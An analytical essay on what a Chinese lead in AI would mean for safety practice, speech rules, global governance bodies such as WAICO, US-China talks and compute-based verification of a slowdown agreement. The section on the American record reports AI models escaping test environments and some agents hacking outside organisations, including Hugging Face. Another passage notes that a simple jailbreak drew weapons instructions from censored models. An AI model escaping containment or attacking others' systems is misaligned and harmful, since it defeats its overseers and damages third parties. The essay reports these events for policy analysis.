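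China's lag currently limits the damage its open-weight models can do, because defenders with early access to a model like Mythos Preview can repair software before anyone can download a model of similar strength. If a Chinese lab led and published its best weights immediately, attackers and defenders would get the model on the same day. Open weights help safety by letting outside researchers examine the model closely, but they can't withdraw it if they find something dangerous.

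Some Chinese labs have become more careful. Concordia AI reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages and that Moonshot has curbed Kimi's use for cyber offence. China has also introduced export controls on AI, though Concordia AI doesn't expect them to end open-weight releases. A staged release gives defenders some time, but users can remove the curbs on an open-weight model.

### Rules on speech and rules on dangerous capabilities

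China regulates the output of public AI services more strictly than the United States does. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to keep politically forbidden content out of its answers. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The Cyberspace Administration of China runs the registration system (Kurtz and Krawiecka 2026, *Who Governs the Machine?*). More recent rules address other social harms and include a ban on AI partners for minors.

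Few of China's binding AI rules deal with catastrophic risks. An article on AI in the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the government to support research and improve its monitoring of risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* points out that the article places no new duties on developers. The State Council announced plans for a comprehensive AI law in 2023, but the legislature has since treated it as less urgent.

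China addresses severe AI risks mainly through guidance and voluntary commitments. The second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, from 2025, says much more than the first about open models and catastrophic risks, and a third version followed in September 2026. TC260, the standards body behind the frameworks, has also proposed eight standards for AI agents. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the accompanying report deals mostly with data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but it also covers limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. Seventeen Chinese companies have made voluntary safety commitments, according to China Daily. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that China will need very good testing to make frontier models safer without heavy regulation.

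Rules on speech do little to prevent dangerous uses. The China Media Project found in February 2026 that models trained to avoid politically sensitive topics still gave instructions for weapons and drugs after a simple jailbreak. The registration rules also cover only services offered to the public, so a lab that used a powerful model only for its own research would not have to register it, even though an AI that helps build its successors is one of the most likely places for loss of control to begin.

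China's system for controlling speech could still be useful for AI safety. The regulator already has a list of public AI services, experience of testing them before launch and the power to keep them off the market. It could add tests for biological or cyber risks without building a new system. It would need experts in those risks, though, and China's main AI safety body is new. Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in early 2025 as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest say in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025) that the association faces substantial challenges at home.

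### The American record in 2026

American labs test and publish more, but they have also had the worst known accidents. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reported that models had escaped their test environments, and some of these models hacked outside organisations. Kimi K3, made by the Chinese lab Moonshot, also escaped a test environment but did not try to break into other companies' websites, according to The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*. The American companies disclosed their own failures, whereas an American security firm reported K3's escape and Moonshot did not immediately comment. The lack of similar reports from Chinese labs is therefore weak evidence that they have had fewer accidents.

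OpenAI responded to its problems by pausing some training and shelving a release. But in February, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, Semafor reported. Safety practice also varies widely outside China. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind highest, but xAI, another American company, came seventh and France's Mistral came last. The institute calls inadequate safety "a global problem, not a regional one". A Chinese lead would therefore look worse for safety if it displaced one of the top three than if it displaced xAI.

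### Whether a follower's conduct predicts a leader's

Chinese labs release open weights partly because they are behind. They adopted the practice while trying to catch up after ChatGPT's release in 2022, and many began by building on Meta's open Llama model, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. A lab with the world's best model would have more to lose by giving it away. If it kept the weights secret, it could monitor its users, and Beijing could shut the model down.

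A lead might also ease China's shortage of chips for safety testing. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) counts safety evaluation among the kinds of work that China's lack of leading chips restricts. China could run more tests if it led because it made plenty of chips, but it would still be short of chips if it led through a very efficient training method.

In other ways, leading would make safe development harder. Chinese labs can now see which dangers appear in American models before they build anything as capable. If they led, they would encounter new dangers first, with less experience in testing for them. Anthropic argues that a close race pushes companies in both countries to release models sooner and with fewer precautions. A narrow Chinese lead would maintain that pressure, and the accidents at American labs show that a lead alone doesn't make a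 developer careful.

China's preparedness would also depend on how it took the lead. A Chinese lab that stole an American model could suddenly be running a system far more capable than any it had tested. If China took the lead in the 2030s through its own chip production, it would have years to turn its voluntary standards into binding rules. CAICT gives loss of control a low priority mainly because it considers the danger distant, so by its own method the priority should rise as AI improves.

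## What a Chinese lead would mean for global AI rules

China is already trying to shape international rules for AI, although its models trail American ones. A lead would give it more control over who can use the best models, but would probably win it few extra votes in the United Nations (UN). A lead would also change the terms on which China and the United States might agree to slow AI development.

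### What China proposes

In July 2025 the Chinese government published a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan. It called for the UN to be the main forum for AI governance, for existing international bodies to write common technical standards, and for developing countries to get help with infrastructure and training. China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) that month, according to Gokce's *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (2026).

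Representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental body, based in Shanghai, that will promote cooperation and keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". The article, from China's state news agency, mentions no power to inspect labs, issue binding rules or punish members.

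Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up* has the fullest public list of WAICO's members. Supercar Blondie is an entertainment site, but its list includes every country that Xinhua names. Ten of the founders are African, and the others include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Pakistan. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, India and all European Union members are not on the list. No founder except China has a lab near the frontier. WAICO could therefore help its members agree on how to buy and use AI, but it couldn't bind the American companies that build the most capable models.

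WAICO's relationship with the UN is ambiguous. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), citing Caixin, describes WAICO as a push to shape governance outside the UN system. But UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called it a "natural development" of an initiative Xi Jinping launched in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Beijing will probably have more say over WAICO's agenda in Shanghai than over the agendas of UN bodies where the United States also sits.

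Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai the day after the signing. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports that he called for AI to stay under human control and compared its development to a symphony of international cooperation rather than a solo by one country. He also objected to stretching the idea of national security, which Washington uses to justify its chip controls. He promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, which is fewer than ten per country each year if spread evenly over more than 100 countries.

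### From better models to influence over rules

Anthropic argues that the political systems in which the most advanced AI is built will shape the rules for its use. The European Union is a partial counterexample because its AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell models there, even though no European lab leads the field. A large market can therefore give a government influence over rules without a technical lead. China also has a large market, so it would have some influence even without the best models.

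A lead would probably help China most in writing technical standards, such as methods for testing a model or for connecting AI agents to other software. Engineers who have built the most advanced systems know which methods work, and other companies may copy the leader's methods before any committee meets. But most international standards are voluntary. At the International Organization for Standardization, a leading country would also need other countries to approve any standard it drafted, because each country's member body has one vote.

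Governments may also hesitate to oppose a country that supplies their technology. In Anthropic's scenario of a close race in 2028, Huawei and Alibaba run data centres across the developing world, giving Beijing significant influence there. The two companies can send older chips abroad because Chinese companies meet their own needs with American chips they buy, smuggle or rent. The American rule on remote access has made that less likely. Chinese models are already popular abroad, but anyone who has downloaded one can keep running it whatever Beijing does.

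Control over access to AI models depends most directly on having the best one. Partners with early access to a model can fix their software before others get the model, as with Claude Mythos Preview. If China led, it could offer early access to WAICO members that accepted its rules and refuse it to others. The offer would be valuable only until another country had a similar model, possibly within months. Chinese labs would also have to keep the weights of their best models secret.

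A technical lead would probably have the least effect on votes in the UN. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American-led resolution on safe AI and a Chinese-led one on helping developing countries build AI capacity, both without a vote. China also recruited WAICO's other 28 founders while Chinese models were behind, though the founders make up only 15% of the UN's 193 members. Trade, aid and older alliances influence governments too, and a better model wouldn't necessarily change their positions. General Assembly resolutions don't bind states, and both China and the United States can veto resolutions in the Security Council.

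### The US-China dialogue

The two governments have also begun to discuss AI directly. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng agreed to set up a formal dialogue and an emergency hotline for AI safety incidents, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. Bessent wanted a shared understanding of the main risks, including AI agents that escape control and attacks by non-state groups. Asked about the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, he blamed OpenAI's management and said the labs could slow down whenever they wanted.

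China's commerce ministry counts the September meeting as the first AI dialogue with the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that it took place within the two countries' regular trade talks. After Xi's state visit to Washington later that week, both governments announced the dialogue in nearly identical terms, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They said they would exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again in November and set up a channel for reporting incidents.

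The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while Beijing called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". President Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the American name doesn't mean the talks focus on systems far more capable than people.

On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He said the governments were still establishing the incident channel. They had scheduled their next round of talks for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

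Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he describes the agreement in two ways. One version requires a human to take part in "any" military decision made by AI, while the other requires this only for the launch of a "major military operation". The narrower version would let AI choose individual targets once a person had approved the operation.

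VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Xi's published remarks, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), are more general. He wanted the two countries to coordinate on AI safety risks and always keep AI under human control. Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

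The agreement is broader than President Biden's November 2024 agreement with Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But it is vaguer, since an officer who approved every AI recommendation within seconds would still count as "involved". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their opponents. He fears that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure will come to rely on its recommendations.

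None of these commitments limits how either country trains or releases its models. The dialogue runs through the trade talks, so it also depends on the wider relationship. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) see new American chip restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington as threats to the improvement in relations.

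### Whether a larger lead helps cooperation

Anthropic thinks a large American lead would make Beijing more willing to cooperate. In its preferred scenario for 2028, the lead attracts allies, who join the United States in setting international norms. Washington can then offer Beijing incentives to cooperate on AI governance and trade. Anthropic expects that if the two countries were level, governments would avoid regulating AI for fear of falling behind.

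Anthropic's Dario Amodei applies similar reasoning to pacing, which means slowing frontier development so that safety work can keep up. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he treats the American lead as the limit on any slowdown, so he wants that lead to be as large as possible.

Qian replies that no lead may ever feel large enough. When she visited Washington, several people told her that stricter controls would make them more comfortable with pacing, but nobody had a clear answer when she asked how far ahead the United States would have to be. She fears that "get ahead first" will become "a permanent cudgel against regulating the speed of technological development".

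Qian's conversations were informal, but they expose a gap in Amodei's argument. If the lead limits how long a slowdown can last, the lead required depends on the slowdown's planned length. The current lead of about seven months would cover a six-month pause, but the goal of having the largest possible lead doesn't specify when a slowdown could start.

AI Futures Project prefers an international framework to a race because it worries most about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. It advises the American government to negotiate a treaty on AI development if it wants friendly relations with China, and to enforce its chip controls properly if it wants confrontation. In 2026 the Trump administration tried to combine talks with tighter controls.

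The talks suggest that cooperation can at least begin without a large lead. They began two months after Kimi K3 narrowed the American lead in July 2026. The Hugging Face attack also took place that July, and the topics Bessent raised suggest that such accidents may have mattered more than the size of the lead.

Tighter controls haven't ended the talks either. Washington restricted remote access to chips three days before the Shenzhen summit, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, but Xi still called for closer coordination on AI safety. This is weak evidence about whether the two countries would agree to slow AI development, because they would have to give up far more than they would for a hotline.

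### How the positions might change if China led

Each of these arguments has different implications if China leads.

| View | With the United States ahead | With China ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Washington has more influence over Beijing | Beijing has more influence over Washington |
| Amodei | American labs can slow down by as much as their lead | Only China can slow down without falling behind |
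| Qian | Americans feel threatened whatever the size of their lead | American fears have a firmer basis, and Chinese leaders may also feel insecure |
| AI Futures Project | An agreement is better than a race | An agreement is still better, but Washington may have less to offer |

If China led, it might not feel free to slow down. By Amodei's reasoning, it could slow down only by as much as its lead, and by less if American labs had more chips and could catch up quickly. Chinese leaders might also share the anxiety Qian describes in Washington and decide that their lead was never safe enough. A lead based on China's own chip production would give them more room to slow down. The Communist Party's interest in control might also push Beijing to do so if it saw a clear danger from AI, even with American labs close behind.

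Xi's speeches are a poor guide to whether a leading China would share its best models, because China is currently behind and benefits when others share technology and loosen their controls. Concordia AI reports that China has introduced export controls on AI, which suggests that Beijing would not share everything. If China led, it would probably keep publishing older models, offer its best ones to partners as a service and deny them to American companies. It could then support cooperation in principle while using access to its models to gain influence.

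The American position might change too. At a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen in November, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation". In the same week he said both he and Xi wanted regulations, according to Fox News, cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. If China led, Washington would have more reason to want limits on the most powerful models, because those limits would mainly restrain China.

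If China led but the United States still had more chips, American officials might expect to regain the lead and refuse any limits on AI. They would want limits most if they thought they couldn't catch up, but Beijing would then have the least reason to accept them. An agreement might therefore be easiest to reach while both governments are unsure who will lead in a few years.

Some politicians' positions on AI rules don't depend on which country is ahead. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and told colleagues that this couldn't wait until 2027. Politicians who fear losing control of AI would have the same reason to want limits if China were ahead.

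### Checking an agreement through compute

An agreement to slow down would work only if each country could tell whether the other was cheating. Model weights are easy to copy and hide. Advanced chips are easier to monitor because few companies make them and large clusters need a lot of electricity. The two governments could therefore limit the compute that a lab uses for training and monitor the chips to check compliance.

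Each country would first declare how many AI chips it had and where they were. Inspectors would then visit a random sample of the declared locations and compare the serial numbers of the chips with the list. If a share f of the listed chips had been moved elsewhere, the probability of finding at least one missing chip in n random checks would be:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of a country's declared chips were missing, 300 random checks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, whether the country had declared one million chips or ten million. CNAS has proposed a chip registry and random checks to help enforce American export controls. AI Futures Project puts the cost at $12 million, out of a $57 million package for better enforcement. An agreement with China could use similar methods, but would need inspectors both governments trusted.

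Inspectors would also have to know what the chips were doing, because the same chips can train a model or serve users. Parrack's proposal to cap only the compute used for research would depend on this. Training usually requires thousands of chips to communicate constantly, while small, separate groups of chips can answer users' requests, so network traffic might help inspectors tell the two apart. But AI agents that practise tasks during training produce answers much as they do for customers, which would make cheating harder to spot.

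Chips missing from the declaration are a bigger problem. By ChinaTalk's count, only about a quarter of the compute located in China comes from legal imports, for which American companies could provide sales records. The companies also know how many of their chips have disappeared, but not where those chips are now. Beijing would be more likely to declare smuggled chips if Washington promised not to punish their owners. For Chinese-made chips, inspectors would need production records from factories such as SMIC's.

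A secret data centre could train a useful model without being very large. Ten thousand H100s, at about 700 watts each, would use seven megawatts before cooling. They could repeat DeepSeek's disclosed training run for V3 in about 12 days. A frontier model needs far more compute, so training one would be harder to hide. But if methods kept improving threefold each year, the same chips could do the work of nine times as many after two years. Limits on compute would therefore have to become stricter over time to have the same effect.

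China's dependence on foreign suppliers currently makes an AI agreement with it easier to verify and enforce. Outsiders can use China's imports of chipmaking machines and memory to estimate how many chips it could make, then compare that estimate with what it declares. If China broke the agreement, the United States and its allies could stop selling it chips and memory or refuse to service its machines.

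Both advantages would shrink as China became independent in chips, which AI Futures Project expects in the 2030s. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind", although he cites its low demand for Nvidia's H200 as a sign that it is building its own supply. If China led because it could make enough chips itself, inspectors would depend much more on the access Beijing chose to give, and Washington would have little to withhold.
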